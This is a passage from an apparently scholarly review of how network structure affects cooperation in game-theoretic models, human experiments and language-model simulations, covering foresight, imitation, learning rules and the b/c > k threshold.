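Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2019), in *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties*, limit agents' foresight in a model designed for networks. Each agent is either a defector, which plays with all its neighbours and always defects, or a cooperator, which stops playing with any neighbour who has exploited it and tries again after a while. If either neighbour refuses to play, both get 0 from that link. A cooperator can therefore stop playing with a defector and keep cooperating with other neighbours.

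After each round, each agent reconsiders its strategy with probability u. It predicts what it would earn over the next h rounds as a cooperator and as a defector, assuming that no neighbour changes strategy, and chooses whichever would earn more. The agent knows how its neighbours have treated it but never sees what they earn.

The cooperators use the same rate u to decide when to forgive. If a neighbour exploited a cooperator t rounds ago, the cooperator plays with that neighbour again with probability 1 − (1 − u)ᵗ, the chance that the neighbour has reconsidered at least once since then. With u = 0.05, the probability is 5% after one round and about 10% after two, and cooperators stay away for 4.6 rounds on average.

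An agent that looks only one round ahead always defects, just as a myopic best responder does. Looking two rounds ahead can change this. Suppose that all of Gil's neighbours cooperate, with b = 3 and c = 1. If he cooperates, he earns 2 from each neighbour in each round, or 4 over the two rounds. If he defects, he earns 3 from each neighbour in the first round, but each has only a 5% chance of playing with him in the second, so he expects a total of just 3.15 from each and therefore cooperates.

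The same calculation gives the benefit-to-cost ratio that an agent surrounded by cooperators needs if it is to go on cooperating, with u = 0.05:

| Rounds the agent looks ahead (h) | b/c must be above |
|---|---|
| 1 | No ratio is high enough |
| 2 | 2.11 |
| 3 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 1.40 |
| No limit | 1.26 |

Cooperation is harder for an agent with only one cooperating neighbour, because it also has to put up with occasional exploitation by the others. Let P be the long-run probability that a cooperator plays in a given round with a neighbour who always defects. In this model, P is the positive solution of

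(1 − u)P² + uP − u = 0

With u = 0.05, P is about 0.205. Suppose that an agent has four neighbours, of whom one cooperates and three defect, and that c = 1. In the long run, its average payoffs per round are:

- **If it cooperates:** b − 1 from the cooperating neighbour, minus 3 × 0.205 lost to the defectors, or about b − 1.61.
- **If it defects:** 0.205b, because the cooperating neighbour plays with it only about a fifth of the time.

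Cooperating is better if 0.795b is greater than 1.61, that is, if b is above about 2.03. For an agent with k neighbours, of whom k_C cooperate, the general condition is

b/c > 1 + (k/k_C) × P/(1 − P)

The condition is hardest to meet for the agent with the most neighbours when only one of them cooperates. If b/c is high enough for that agent, cooperation eventually spreads from any two neighbouring cooperators to the whole network. The long-horizon threshold is therefore about 2.03 when nobody has more than four neighbours, and about 3.06 when nobody has more than eight. Cooperation is easier with fewer neighbours, as under the rule b/c > k, but these thresholds are much lower than the 4 and 8 that imitators need under death-birth updating.

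Dercole and colleagues treat the unlimited horizon only as a mathematical limit, because agents who ignore changes in their neighbours' strategies can't sensibly predict far ahead. With u = 0.05, a neighbour is more likely than not to reconsider within 14 rounds. They therefore simulated agents who looked between two and five rounds ahead, on networks of 1,000 agents. Starting from 1% cooperators, cooperation took over on every network they tried if b/c was high enough. The ratio needed was well below the one that their theory guarantees is sufficient for the same horizon. It fell as agents looked further ahead and rose when the average number of neighbours doubled from four to eight.

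Limited foresight therefore hurts cooperation in this model. An agent that looks further ahead is more likely to notice that defecting will cost it its partners. This effect also depends on the cooperators' willingness to shut out defectors. If cooperators always played with everyone, defecting would be best at any benefit and with any amount of foresight. The longer they stay away, the lower the threshold:

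| Rate at which cooperators expect defectors to reconsider | Average rounds they stay away | Long-horizon threshold with at most four neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 2.57 |
| 0.05 | 4.6 | 2.03 |
| 0.025 | 6.9 | 1.69 |

Foresight also helps cooperation get started. Suppose a single cooperator has four neighbours and b/c is above the threshold. If the cooperator reconsiders first, it will defect, since none of its neighbours cooperate. If a neighbour reconsiders first, it will start to cooperate. When agents reconsider rarely, each of the five is equally likely to be first, so the chance of a second cooperator is about 80%. Imitators do much worse. Dercole and colleagues simulated agents who copied more successful neighbours under strong selection, again starting with 1% cooperators. Cooperation died out even when b/c was 5,000, except on networks with hubs where all the initial cooperators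 were hubs.

Hubs matter less when agents look ahead. A hub with 100 neighbours, only one of whom cooperates, would need b/c to be above about 27 to cooperate. In the simulations, hubs therefore made it harder for cooperation to take over if the first cooperators were placed at random, and moderately easier if the first cooperators were the hubs themselves.

The agents have a short horizon but are less limited in other ways. Each knows how cooperators behave and how often agents reconsider, and can calculate the resulting probabilities. Dercole and colleagues report that their results also hold when agents make a significant number of errors in these calculations. But agents can choose only between two fixed strategies. If an agent could plan each of its next h moves separately, it would plan to defect in the last one, since it ignores everything afterwards. Restricting agents to fixed strategies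 rules out such plans and so avoids the problem of a known last round.

Cooperation is also easier when cooperators can avoid particular neighbours, because they don't have to punish one neighbour for what another did. Dercole and colleagues expect similar results for other forms of reciprocity, but have only preliminary simulations of tit for tat to support this.

### Networks that are easy to think through

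People may also differ in how many steps ahead they can work out other people's reactions. Gallo and colleagues study this with the favour-exchange model from the previous section, in which refusing a favour ends a link. The cost of a favour is again more than the value of one link but less than the value of two. Fully rational players therefore keep a link if they would eventually lose at least two links by deleting it.

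To see whether a network is stable in this sense, a player has to work out which links would survive if someone deleted one. If any would, the player has to check the smaller network in the same way, and so on until no links are left. Gallo and colleagues call the number of steps the network's cognitive complexity. A ring takes one step, because losing any link makes all the others collapse. Two triangles that share a player take two steps, since one triangle survives the collapse of the other, and three triangles take three. Gallo and colleagues proved that single rings are the only networks with a complexity of one.

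An experiment tested the idea with 225 students at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, using six stable networks and five unstable ones. In each round, the computer picked a player, who could delete one link or keep them all. The game ended when no links were left or when everyone in turn had chosen to keep theirs. Players earned 110 points for each link they deleted and 100 for each of their links that survived. In a triangle, a player who keeps both links can earn 200, but one who deletes a link will usually end up with only 110, because the others then have a reason to delete theirs.

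The students first played on two networks. They then played on all eleven networks against computer players that always made the best choice, and finally returned to playing with each other. In the first phase, the type of network had little effect on their decisions. What mattered more was how generous they were. Students who had kept all the money in an earlier test of generosity had about 60% higher odds of deleting a link. (The odds are the probability of deleting a link divided by the probability of keeping them all.)

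After practising against the computer, the students responded to the network, and their generosity no longer made a clear difference. The table shows the odds of deleting a link in the final phase relative to those in unstable networks, which are set at 1.

| Stable network | Steps to work out | Odds of deleting a link |
|---|---|---|
| One triangle | 1 | 0.21 |
| One ring of four or five players | 1 | 0.18 |
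| Two or three triangles sharing a player | 2 or 3 | 0.79 (not clearly different from 1) |

A fully rational player has the same reason to keep a link in all these networks, because deleting it would cost two links. The students kept their links much more often when they could see this in one step. The theory of social quilts predicts that networks made of several triangles will do well, since a mistake in one triangle doesn't spread to the others, but this protection didn't make people more cooperative in the experiment.

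Only 367 of the 1,501 decisions in the two phases were about stable networks. The more complex networks also had five to seven players, compared with three to five in the single rings, so some of the difference may be due to size. But the effect of practice suggests that understanding was part of the problem, since in the final phase the students' decisions were no longer clearly worse than their decisions against the computer.

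Limited reasoning hurts cooperation in a stable network, because people may delete a link for a small gain without foreseeing the collapse that follows. In an unstable network it could have the opposite effect, since people who don't foresee the collapse may keep links that a rational player would delete. People might also keep such links out of kindness. Gallo and colleagues used computer opponents partly to distinguish between these two explanations, because people have no reason to be kind to a computer.

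## Experiments with people and language models

Experiments can test both the decision rules that network models assume, such as copying neighbours who earned more, and the outcomes they predict, such as more cooperation when people's neighbours stay the same. People might cooperate as much as a model predicts but for different reasons than it assumes.

In most of the experiments, participants play on computers for real money and don't know who their neighbours are. In each round they choose the same action toward all their neighbours, then see what each neighbour did and usually what each earned. Many experimenters add a control in which they shuffle everyone's position after every round, to measure the effect of the network.

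### Fixed and shuffled neighbours

In 2010, Arne Traulsen and co-authors published an experiment with 400 people in groups of 16. Each group played 25 rounds on a 4 × 4 grid that wrapped around at the edges, so everyone had four neighbours. Players in fifteen groups kept the same neighbours throughout, while those in the other ten had new ones each round. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (2012) and found no significant difference between the two treatments. Cooperation declined at a similar rate in both, and the median player earned €15.40 with fixed neighbours and €15.00 with changing ones.

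Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, copied Nowak and May's model as closely as they could. They placed 169 volunteers on a 13 × 13 grid with eight neighbours each. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and every other payoff was zero. Participants played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 with shuffled ones, and 58 with fixed neighbours again.

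In the first part, cooperation started above 50%, fell for about 25 rounds and settled near 20%, where it stayed throughout the shuffled part. When the neighbours were fixed again, cooperation started at 32% and fell to about the same level. Grujić and her co-authors also simulated players who copy the best earner on the same grid with the same payoffs. Depending on the starting arrangement, either nearly all of these players ended up cooperating or none did, and the simulations never produced a level near 20%.

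Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, compared different fixed networks. In each experiment, 24 people recruited online played ten rounds of a public goods game in which each person's contributions benefited that person and five neighbours. The networks ranged from four separate groups of six, with everyone in a group linked to each other, to a network with random links.

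The network had no significant effect on average contributions, although people who cooperate more when their neighbours do might be expected to contribute most in the separate groups, where they can encourage each other. Suri and Watts then added artificial players who always contributed everything or nothing. People cut their contributions next to a free rider as readily as they raised them next to a generous player, and generosity spread only to direct neighbours.

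BIFI, a research institute in Zaragoza, ran the largest of these experiments. On one day in December 2011, 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 played from the computer rooms of 42 Spanish schools. Of these, 625 were on a 25 × 25 grid with four neighbours each, and 604 were on a network where people had between 2 and 16 neighbours. The payoffs were the same as on the 13 × 13 grid. Everyone played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours and then 59 with shuffled ones.

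Cooperation on both networks fell quickly from about 60% to 40%, then slowly to about 30%. Simulations of imitators had suggested that cooperation would be especially high on the unequal network, but it followed nearly the same course on both. People cooperated in 37% of the fixed rounds on the grid and 41% on the unequal network, compared with 29% and 32% in the shuffled rounds. That gap of about eight points is weak evidence for an effect of fixed neighbours, because the shuffled rounds always came second, after everyone had seen cooperation decline.

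The comparison between the two networks also couldn't test whether people copy hubs with high total payoffs. In the simulations by Santos and colleagues, cooperating hubs attract imitators because their total payoffs are large. The experimenters instead showed participants each neighbour's payoff per link, to stop them from guessing how many neighbours others had. If half of everyone's neighbours cooperate, a cooperating hub with 16 neighbours earns 56 and a defector with four earns 20, but participants would have seen 3.5 for the hub and 5 for the defector. The experiment does show that an unequal network doesn't help by itself.

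### Which experiments met the condition b/c > k

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, instead attributed these results to benefits that were too small in most of the experiments to satisfy the rule b/c > k.

Some of these games have no single b and c. Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection, and let a defector earn T and a cooperator S when they meet. The number to compare with k is then

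(T + R − P − S)/(T + P − R − S)

With the usual benefit b and cost c, this equals b/c. With BIFI's payoffs of 10, 7, 0 and 0, it is 17/3, or about 5.7. That is more than the four neighbours each agent has on BIFI's grid but less than the eight on the 13 × 13 grid.

Rand and colleagues ran two experiments to test the rule. In a laboratory at Yale, 109 students played 50 rounds on small rings, with two neighbours each and b/c = 6. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed and declined when they were shuffled. Online, 1,163 people played 15 rounds on rings of about 24 players, where k and b/c could each be 2, 4 or 6.

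Cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game in the three online combinations where b/c was above k, and kept falling in the other six. Cooperators formed clusters only when b/c was above k, and even then cooperation declined if positions were shuffled. Because a higher b/c could encourage cooperation on any network, Rand and colleagues also controlled for b/c. The difference in final-round cooperation was then barely significant (p = 0.047), while the difference in clustering was much clearer (p < 0.001).

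Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) tested the rule again in *Do people imitate when making decisions*, with 144 people on 4 × 4 grids. The payoffs were equivalent to b = 5 and c = 1, with 1 added to every payoff. Since b/c was greater than 4, they expected 45% to 60% cooperation. Instead, cooperation fell from 50% to around 30% within about ten rounds, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators. Grujić and Lenaerts concluded that their results did not support those of Rand and colleagues.

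The rule b/c > k is accurate only for large populations, and these groups had 16 players. Under the exact formula of Allen and colleagues, (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), b/c must exceed 7, so the theory did not predict cooperation in the 2020 experiment. The table applies the same formula to the other experiments.

| Experiment | Players per network | k | b/c or equivalent | Exact threshold | Result with fixed neighbours |
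|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grids (2010) | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | Cooperation declined |
| 13 × 13 grid (2010) | 169 | 8 | 5.7 | 8.7 | Fell to about 20% |
| Online public goods game (2011) | 24 | 5 | 2.7 | 7.9 | No difference between networks |
| BIFI's 25 × 25 grid (2012) | 625 | 4 | 5.7 | 4.04 | Fell to about 30% |
| Yale rings (2014) | About 8 | 2 | 6 | 3 | Stayed high |
| Online rings, k = 2 (2014) | About 24 | 2 | 4 or 6 | 2.2 | Levelled off |
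| Online rings, k = 4 (2014) | About 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | Levelled off |
| 4 × 4 grids (2020) | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 | Fell to about 30% |

(The formula doesn't apply to the separate groups of six in the online public goods game, where no benefit would be large enough.)

Only BIFI's grid clearly contradicts the rule. BIFI's unequal network is harder to judge because its threshold depends on the exact pattern of links. The threshold is probably higher than the network's average degree of 3.1, as on the random networks of Allen and colleagues.

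Rand and colleagues give two reasons to discount the BIFI result: BIFI ran each network only once, and teenagers may experiment more than older participants. The single run is a fair statistical concern, although a grid of 625 people has room for many separate clusters of cooperators, and none spread. More experimentation by teenagers would matter because random changes of action break up clusters.

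In the online games where b/c was above k, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defecting 5.1% of the time, compared with 14.1% in the other games. At a rate of 5.1%, the theory's b/c threshold for four neighbours rises from 4 to about 5. People apparently switched less when cooperation was more worthwhile, whereas the theory treats switching as an error with a fixed rate. This makes the rule hard to test, because the threshold partly depends on how people respond to the payoffs.

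An older experiment by Oliver Kirchkamp and Rosemarie Nagel is another possible exception. It used b/c = 5 with four neighbours, and cooperation did not last. But the participants had to work out the payoffs from what they and their neighbours earned, which probably led them to experiment a lot.

### Moody conditional cooperation

On the 13 × 13 grid, participants who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. After defecting, they were no more likely to cooperate when more neighbours had cooperated, and sometimes slightly less likely. Grujić and colleagues called this moody conditional cooperation, because a player's response to the neighbours depends on the player's own last action, or "mood".

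Not everyone played this way. The table shows how the 169 participants were classified in each part of the experiment. "Mostly" means more than two-thirds of the time, whatever the neighbours did.

| Type of player | Fixed neighbours | Shuffled neighbours | Fixed neighbours again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperated | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Mostly cooperated | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Moody conditional cooperators | 125 | 92 | 91 |
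| Mostly defected | 26 | 36 | 36 |
| Always defected | 15 | 38 | 33 |

An example shows why cooperation declines among such players. Suppose that people who have just cooperated do so again with probability 0.4 + 0.4x, where x is the share of their neighbours who cooperated, and people who have just defected cooperate with probability 0.2. If 60% of a well-mixed population cooperates at first, cooperation falls to 46%, 38% and 33% over the next three rounds and settles at about 29%. The numbers are only illustrative, but cooperation followed a similar pattern in the experiments.

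The rule in this example doesn't depend on payoffs or the number of neighbours. On a grid, clusters of cooperators don't last either. Each member of a square of four cooperators has two cooperating neighbours out of four and keeps cooperating with probability 0.6, so all four continue only 13% of the time. Outsiders don't consider how much the cluster's members earn, so they don't copy them.

*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) simulated a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators. Cooperation was about as common on every kind of network as in a well-mixed population. The BIFI experiment, designed partly to test this prediction, found both the predicted outcome and the moody pattern on the grid and the unequal network. The simulation didn't predict the slow decline in cooperation in later rounds. BIFI's explanation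 is that moody conditional cooperators gradually give up and become defectors.

The experiments give conflicting evidence on whether people behave this way to reward and punish particular neighbours. On the 13 × 13 grid, participants responded quite differently when their neighbours changed every round, as expected if they were reciprocating. In the 4 × 4 experiment of 2010, participants followed the same moody pattern whether or not their neighbours changed, which suggests habit or learning instead of a plan to influence anyone.

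Participants also had to take the same action toward all their neighbours. This made reciprocity difficult because, like Gil, they could not punish one neighbour alone. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) counts four experiments with at least 100 people on a fixed, sparse network, and identifies this requirement as one of their limits. It cites newer evidence that people on fixed networks cooperate more when they can choose a separate action for each neighbour. Low cooperation in the experiments is therefore not strong evidence about friends or firms, who can usually end one relationship and keep the rest.

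### Do people copy successful neighbours?

Imitation is hard to tell from other behaviour when players have only two actions. On the 13 × 13 grid, more than 70% of choices matched what the best earner nearby had just done. But the share was about as high when Grujić and colleagues randomly rearranged the players on the grid in their data, keeping each player's sequence of choices the same. In questionnaires afterwards, no player reported copying the best earner.

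The match is misleading because the best earner is usually a defector, so anyone who defects for any reason seems to be imitating. In the reanalysis of the 4 × 4 data, Grujić and colleagues found that about 75% of choices matched the best earner, which was slightly more than chance would produce but a statistically significant difference. Participants were also more likely to switch actions when the best-paid neighbour using the other action out-earned them by more, as the Fermi rule predicts.

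Those participants often switched even when all four neighbours were doing the same as they were, so they could not have been copying a neighbour. Grujić and her co-authors fitted three rules to the data: copying the best earner, the Fermi rule (both with random switching) and moody conditional cooperation. They then simulated each rule on grids, some much larger than the original. With the fitted amount of randomness, none of the rules produced more cooperation on a fixed grid than with shuffled neighbours. Even if people do imitate to some extent, they may do it too erratically for a network to increase cooperation.

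The BIFI data show no such effect of payoffs. The largest difference in earnings per link between nearby cooperators and defectors did not help predict a participant's next action.

Grujić and Lenaerts tested in 2020 whether people copy successful neighbours. They showed 80 participants what their neighbours had done and earned, and showed the other 64 only what their neighbours had done. If people do copy successful neighbours, the two groups should play differently. The overall distributions of cooperation and earnings did not differ significantly between the groups, but choices in individual rounds did. People who saw earnings had about 28% lower odds of cooperating, and they were more likely to switch to a neighbour's action when that neighbour had earned more, especially if the gap was large.

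This is the best evidence that people on networks imitate success. However, Grujić and Lenaerts treated every choice as a separate observation, although each person made 50 choices and influenced those of their neighbours. Their tests therefore probably overstate how certain the differences are. The result also counts against the theory, which predicts that imitation helps cooperators on a network. In this experiment defectors earned more, so people who copied success learned to defect.

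### Learning from one's own payoffs

People who pay no attention to their neighbours can also look like moody conditional cooperators. Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, simulated players who follow a kind of aspiration rule. Each player has a probability p of cooperating and a target payoff A. After each round, it compares its average payoff per neighbour, r, with the target:

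s = tanh(β(r − A))

The function tanh maps any number to one between −1 and 1 with the same sign, so s is positive if the player is satisfied and negative if not. A satisfied player raises p by (1 − p)s after cooperating and lowers it by ps after defecting. A dissatisfied player moves p in the opposite direction.

Ezaki and colleagues used payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Players also did the opposite of what they intended 20% of the time. With a target of 0.5, a defector is always satisfied, because it earns at least 1. A cooperator with four neighbours is dissatisfied only if none of them cooperates. For a player who starts with p = 0.5, and with β = 0.4, the probability of cooperating in the next round is as follows:

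| Player's last action | No neighbours cooperated | All four cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 44% | 73% |
| Defected | 44% | 22% |

Cooperating neighbours reward a player for whatever it just did, which encourages both cooperators and defectors to repeat their last action. In a whole population, the effect on defectors is much milder than in the table, because most players who have just defected already have a low p. This produces the moody pattern, even though the players know nothing about their neighbours' actions. The pattern appeared on a grid, on a random network and in well-mixed groups, but only when the target was between S and P. Players with higher or lower targets behaved differently from the people in the experiments.

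Other accounts fit parts of the same data. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) also explains moody behaviour by learning. Ezaki and colleagues say that an earlier learning model of this kind had moody responses built in, whereas theirs does not. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) fits the BIFI data with a model in which people weigh their own gain against the wish to do what others do. An experiment that only records choices can't easily distinguish between these explanations.

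Learning can even account for the results that seem to confirm b/c > k. In *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, simulated learners with two neighbours cooperated more on a fixed network than on a shuffled one when b/c was 6, but not when it was 2. Rand and colleagues had found the same pattern with people. The simulated learners had a target payoff of 1. A cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earns 6 − 2 = 4 when b/c is 6, which is above the target, but 2 − 2 = 0 when b/c is 2, which is below it.

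Rand and colleagues make a similar point themselves. A cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earns b − kc, which is positive exactly when b/c > k. People who are willing to cooperate as long as they don't end up worse off than if everyone defected would therefore follow this rule without copying anyone. So an experiment can confirm the rule without showing that people imitate each other, which theorists assumed when they derived it.

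### Fair-minded people in well-connected positions

*Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that an unequal network can change behaviour if the right people occupy the hubs. The experiment used the ultimatum game instead of the prisoner's dilemma. A proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, here 100 units, and if the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money would accept any positive offer, but many people reject offers they consider unfair.

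Each group had 24 proposers and 24 responders. In the first stage, everyone played with new partners each round, and responders stated the smallest offer they would accept. The experimenters picked out the six most demanding responders, whom they called leaders. In the second stage, everyone had a fixed place on a network where each proposer was linked to four responders. The experimenters tried three arrangements:

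- Every responder had four proposers, and the leaders had random positions.
- Six responders had seven proposers each and the other 18 had three. The leaders were next to each other among those with three.
- The network was the same, but the leaders were the six responders with seven proposers.

Offers and demands were highest in the third arrangement, where proposers offered 47.9 on average, close to an even split. They were lowest on the regular network.

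More than 90% of proposers made offers close to the myopic best response to their responders' demands in the previous round, so they were not being generous. Suppose a proposer makes the same offer to four responders, and ordinary responders accept 30 while leaders insist on 50. With one leader among the four, offering 30 earns 3 × 70 = 210 and offering 50 earns 4 × 50 = 200, so the proposer offers 30. With two leaders, offering 30 earns only 140, so the proposer offers 50. The average proposer is connected to one leader on the regular network and to 1.75 when the leaders are the hubs.

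In the first stage, the leaders' insistence cost them money, because proposers rarely met the same leader twice. With fixed partners, the leaders earned more than the other responders. Ordinary responders who shared a proposer with a leader then raised their own demands, since they could do so without losing money.

In the earlier comparison by Roca and colleagues, networks made little difference to best responders in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games. The network matters in this experiment because the players differ, and some stick to their demands even when this lowers their payoff. The experiment used a different game and placed the leaders deliberately, so it doesn't show that hubs promote cooperation. On a real network, the hubs may be no more fair-minded than anyone else.

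### Language models in place of people

Researchers increasingly use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, as substitutes for people in simulations of social behaviour. The BIFI experiment is a good test of this substitution because it recorded thousands of individual choices. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated it with a language model in place of each student. They kept the same networks, payoffs and sequence of shuffled neighbours, and called the actions "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise the game. In each round, a model saw what its neighbours had done and earned per link in the previous round.

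The researchers first ran nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the grid. The models cooperated at very different rates, so the rest of the study used the closest match to the human data, a version of Meta's Llama 4. Its cooperation rate fell early and then levelled off. Results were similar on the two networks, as they had been with people. The table compares how often participants cooperated. The spread is the standard deviation between individuals, in percentage points.

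| Network | People: average | People: spread | Llama 4: average | Llama 4: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
| Unequal, fixed | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |
| Grid, shuffled | 29.2% | 20.9 | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| Unequal, shuffled | 32.2% | 20.9 | 36.1% | 8.9 |

The model's averages are within four to nine percentage points of the human averages. This match is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose the model for how well it matched people on the grid. However, they didn't use the other three conditions to choose it.

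The model differed much more from people in how individuals behaved. Some students nearly always cooperated and others hardly ever did, but the copies of Llama 4 on the grid were almost interchangeable. Their individual cooperation rates had a spread of 6.9 points, close to the roughly 6.4 points expected if 625 identical agents each cooperated at random 29% of the time over 51 rounds. Giving the agents different personas, such as a student of a particular gender, didn't change the results much.

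The decision rules didn't match either. Llama 4 responded to its neighbours' cooperation, but often more steeply than people did. On the fixed grid, its probability of cooperating after it had cooperated typically differed from the human probability by about 40 percentage points. After defecting, it responded to cooperating neighbours in the opposite direction from people. Replacing 20% of the agents with ones that chose at random reduced the 40-point gap to about 25 points.

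A smaller study, *NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025), suggests that the network can affect cooperation among language models with different personalities. Qiu gave 50 copies of a small Llama model personalities from the Myers–Briggs test, which sorts people into 16 types. The agents could treat each neighbour differently. They cooperated most on a regular network and less when Qiu added random shortcuts. On a network with hubs, changing only the hubs' personalities raised cooperation from 28% to 67%.

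This resembles the ultimatum experiment, where the effect of the network also depended on who held the central positions. But the instructions given to the model largely determined who cooperated. In two-agent games, agents with "feeling" personalities cooperated 76% of the time and those with "thinking" personalities 22%. Hubs may also have influence partly because an agent that chooses separately for each neighbour makes more choices if it has more neighbours.

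The models in both studies were much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. Since the nine models on BIFI's grid differed greatly from one another, these results are a poor guide to how a stronger model would play.

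## Arguments over whether the predictions carry over to rational agents

The people and language models in these experiments are not fully rational, so their choices can't show what fully rational agents would do in the same position. Researchers have had to argue about that from theory, and some see no need for the predictions to hold for rational agents.

### Models of selection and habit

If payoffs stand for offspring, nobody in the model chooses a strategy, so what a rational agent would do is irrelevant. The psychologist Colman (2003) takes this view in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction*. He writes that evolutionary game theory deals with interaction "driven by mindless adaptive processes", and sets it aside as not directly relevant to whether social interaction can be rational.

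This defence works for bacteria, but anyone who uses it gives up any claim about agents who deliberate. Many papers don't commit to it. *Spatial prisoner's dilemma optimally played in small-world networks* (2024) attributes its rule of copying the neighbour with the highest payoff to "genetic evolution or social learning", which are very different things. Segovia-Martin calls the same rule a behavioural heuristic, "copy success". That is a claim about people's habits, which the experiments support only weakly.

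*Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) argues that people drop heuristics that do badly, so a lasting heuristic should do reasonably well even against a rational opponent. In the paper's model, an imitator repeatedly plays one opponent and copies the opponent's last action only if it earned more than the imitator's own. The opponent knows this rule, never makes a mistake, and tries to finish with the largest possible lead in earnings.

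In any symmetric game with two players and two actions, an opponent's total lead over an imitator never exceeds the largest payoff gap possible in a single round. In a prisoner's dilemma with b = 3 and c = 1, the opponent can defect once, earning 3 while the imitator loses 1. The imitator then defects forever and the lead stays at 4. In rock-paper-scissors, however, the opponent can win every round by beating whatever the imitator has just copied, so the lead keeps growing.

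The idea came from an experiment in which people competed against computer programs in a simulated market. On average they easily beat every program except the one that imitated the best earner.

Being hard to beat is only a modest advantage, though, since a player who always defects can't be beaten in the prisoner's dilemma either. The result also applies to two players facing each other, whereas an imitator on a network copies neighbours who also play with other people.

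With only two players, copying can be a strategy that a rational player might choose. Ueda (2025) points out in *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* that this kind of imitation is the same as grim trigger in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two imitators who start by cooperating are therefore in equilibrium if δ ≥ c/b.

### Does adaptation lead to rational choices?

A more ambitious defence is that simple agents eventually reach the same outcomes as rational ones. The idea goes back to John Nash's 1950 thesis. As the online essay *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* recounts, Nash suggested that players need not know the whole game or reason in complicated ways to reach an equilibrium. They could do so just by learning from experience which actions yield higher payoffs.

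Predictions for a well-mixed population that follows the replicator equation largely carry over to rational agents. Roca and colleagues explain that every stable resting point of the equation is a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population ends up defecting, as rational players would in a single round.

Population dynamics and rational play also lead to the same result in the Hawk–Dove game, which has the same structure as the snowdrift game. In the essay's version, two hawks fight and lose 1 each, two doves get 1 each, and a hawk who meets a dove gets 2 while the dove gets nothing. If a share h of the population are hawks, a hawk earns 2 − 3h on average and a dove earns 1 − h. The population settles where these are equal, at h = 1/2. Two rational players who follow the same strategy would also play hawk half the time.

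Some populations never settle into a stable mix of types. Male side-blotched lizards, for example, come in three types, each of which outcompetes one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the share of each type keeps rising and falling.

A more basic problem is that cooperators cluster on networks, so imitators can keep cooperating even when each would earn more that round by defecting. Such cooperation is not an equilibrium of the one-shot game.

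Whether people reach the rational choice by imitation depends partly on whom they copy. Ueda describes an earlier result about markets in which a few firms choose how much to produce. Suppose there are two firms, each unit costs 3 to make, and the price is 15 minus total output. If each produces 4 units, each makes a profit of 16 and neither can gain by changing only its own output.

Suppose one firm makes 5 units by mistake. The price falls to 6, so that firm earns 15 and its rival earns 12. The mistake lowered that firm's profit, but the rival sees that it earned more and copies it. Further mistakes like this push both firms up to 6 units, where the price equals the cost and neither earns anything. A firm that instead copied its counterpart in another, similar market would see that making 4 units earned 16, and would go back to 4.

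Imitation works well in the second case because the two firms are in the same position, which neighbours on a network usually are not.

In the discussion below the essay, its authors agree that if simple agents fail to reach an equilibrium, that is not a compelling argument that rational agents would fail too. Finding out requires modeling rational agents directly. By the same reasoning, cooperation among imitators is not evidence that rational agents would cooperate.

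The paper also cites a 1993 result by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer about rational players who are unsure what kind of opponent they face. Such players learn to play an equilibrium of the repeated game, roughly as long as no player starts by ruling out something that can happen. But the repeated prisoner's dilemma has both cooperative and uncooperative equilibria, and the result doesn't show which one they would learn.

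### One rational player among imitators

Sceptics think the cooperation in these models is an artefact of agents copying one another. *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation* (2009) attributes the well-known cooperation on grids to one rule, copying the best earner. Roca and colleagues, who found that the network had little effect on best responders, call it "very risky" to generalise from one model to others.

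*Is Life (or at least socio-economic aspects of it) just Spin and Games?* (2019) starts from rational agents, then adopts bounded rationality to make their collective behaviour simple enough to study. It acknowledges that this departs from strict rationality.

The usual argument is that a rational player would defect. This is true in a single round whatever the neighbours do, but over many rounds it depends on how they react. Colman stresses that the best choice in a game is generally undefined without assumptions about the other players.

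Suppose everyone on a large grid has four neighbours and is cooperating, with b = 6 and c = 1. Everyone copies their highest-earning neighbour except Gil, who is rational and knows that the others imitate.

| Round | Gil's payoff if he always cooperates | Gil's payoff if he always defects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 24 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Every later round | 20 | 0 |

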